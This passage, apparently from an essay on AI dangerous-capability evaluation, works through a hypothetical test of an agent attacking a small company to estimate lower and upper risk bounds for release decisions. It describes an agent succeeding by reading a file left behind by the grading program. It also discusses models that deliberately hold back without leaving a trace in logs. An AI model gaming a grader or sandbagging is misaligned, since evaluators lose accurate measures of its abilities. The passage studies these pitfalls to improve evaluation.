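The lower estimate includes the help that already exists in the target setting and whatever the model builds during the run. The upper estimate adds anything someone in the threat scenario could plausibly build or buy. Neither estimate should include help that nobody in the target setting could have.

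In a hypothetical test, a person with little knowledge of hacking pays for access to a model, directs an agent to attack one small company with no security staff, and leaves it to work for a day. The agent succeeds if it copies the customer records. The test gives the agent four kinds of help.

| Help in the test | Exists in the target setting? | Who could build it? | Could the model build it? | Include in |
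|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal with standard tools | Yes | Anyone can download it | No need | Both estimates |
| Toolkit of high-level commands | Not yet | A programmer, in two weeks | Partly | Upper estimate |
| Complete map of the network | No | Only an insider | Only by exploring | Neither |
| Restart after an alarm | No | Nobody | No | Neither |

The evaluators run the agent 100 times at each level of help.

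| Condition | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| All four kinds of help | 80 |
| Without restarts | 65 |
| Without restarts or the map | 50 |
| Terminal only, with time to write its own tools | 20 |

A random agent succeeds in 5 of 100 runs when it picks commands from the toolkit and in none when it types into the terminal. A professional tester succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts with the toolkit and 8 of 10 without it. The task is therefore possible with either interface, and the toolkit rarely succeeds without a capable model to direct it. If the random agent had succeeded 45 times, the toolkit would have been the main danger, and restricting the model would have achieved little.

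The evaluators then read the logs. In 5 of the 20 successes with only a terminal, the agent found the records in a file the grading program had left behind. The evaluators delete the file, repeat all 100 runs, and get 15 successes. Many of the runs with the toolkit failed because the toolkit rejected valid requests over a punctuation mark and gave no reason. An attacker would fix that in an hour, so the evaluators fix it too, and successes with the toolkit rise from 50 to 60.

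The lower estimate is 15% and the upper is 60%. The original test, with all four kinds of help, would have given 80%. With 100 runs each, the uncertainty from chance alone is about 9% to 23% for the lower estimate and about 50% to 69% for the upper.

The decision also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose the evaluators put the chance of a serious attempt on such a company at 10%, and a successful one would cause the $500 million loss from the earlier calculation. At the lower estimate, the probability of the loss is 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%. This is below the break-even point of 2.5% and supports releasing the model with ordinary monitoring. At the upper estimate, the probability is 6%, which supports blocking hacking requests before release. Neither estimate supports a pause that costs $1 billion.

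The upper estimate should be the guide here, because two weeks of programming is a low barrier and one person could share the toolkit with everyone else. If building the toolkit had taken a team of specialists three years, the lower estimate would have been the better guide for now.

The answer also depends on how the evaluators described the threat. Both estimates concern one chosen company. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who would settle for any of ten similar companies would get into at least one about 80% of the time, even at the lower estimate. Evaluators who worry about that attacker need to specify a different target setting and repeat the calculation.

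### Where the procedure breaks down

Evaluators can't safely remove some of the help an interface gives, such as the simulated bank in a replication test. They can still test the parts of the task separately, though success on every part doesn't establish success on the whole. They can also study real incidents and run the harmless portions in the real world, as Anthropic did when it had Claude run a small shop. But they can't measure the lower estimate, which is what the model could do without the help, and should report it as unknown. The decision then rests on the upper estimate, measured with the help in place, which makes false alarms more likely.

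A model may also hold back. OpenAI's remedy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to use "a conservative upper bound" based on results where the model did not hold back. The first option requires evaluators to notice the problem, but the logs may not contain the evidence. Starace's logs recorded the tool calls made before a content filter blocked a response, but not the model's reasoning, so nobody could work out what had triggered the filter. A model that underperforms without leaving a trace lowers both estimates, so the upper one is no longer an upper bound.

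The effect of one kind of help can also depend on the others. In the invented test, removing the map lowered the score by 15 points while the agent still had the toolkit, but without the toolkit the drop might have been 2 points or 40. Testing every combination of four kinds of help takes 16 conditions, and even a few conditions are expensive when the tests are long. The invented test's six sets of 100 runs would cost about $100,000 at $168 per run, the cost of a median run on AISI's Zero Energy range with GPT-6.2 Astra. That model succeeded in all 12 of AISI's runs, which is compatible with any true success rate above about 74%. A test of that size can therefore reveal a large interface gap but would easily miss one of 15 points.

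Finally, the answers in the table of help go out of date. "A programmer, in two weeks" may become "the model, in an hour" with the next release, which would move the toolkit from the upper estimate to the lower one. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds an analysis in between if it deploys a significantly more capable model. A new toolkit for an existing model does not trigger an extra analysis, although in the example it would immediately raise the success rate from 15% to 60%. Evaluators could put an expiry date on each range and bring it forward when somebody publishes a toolkit they had assumed would take weeks to build.
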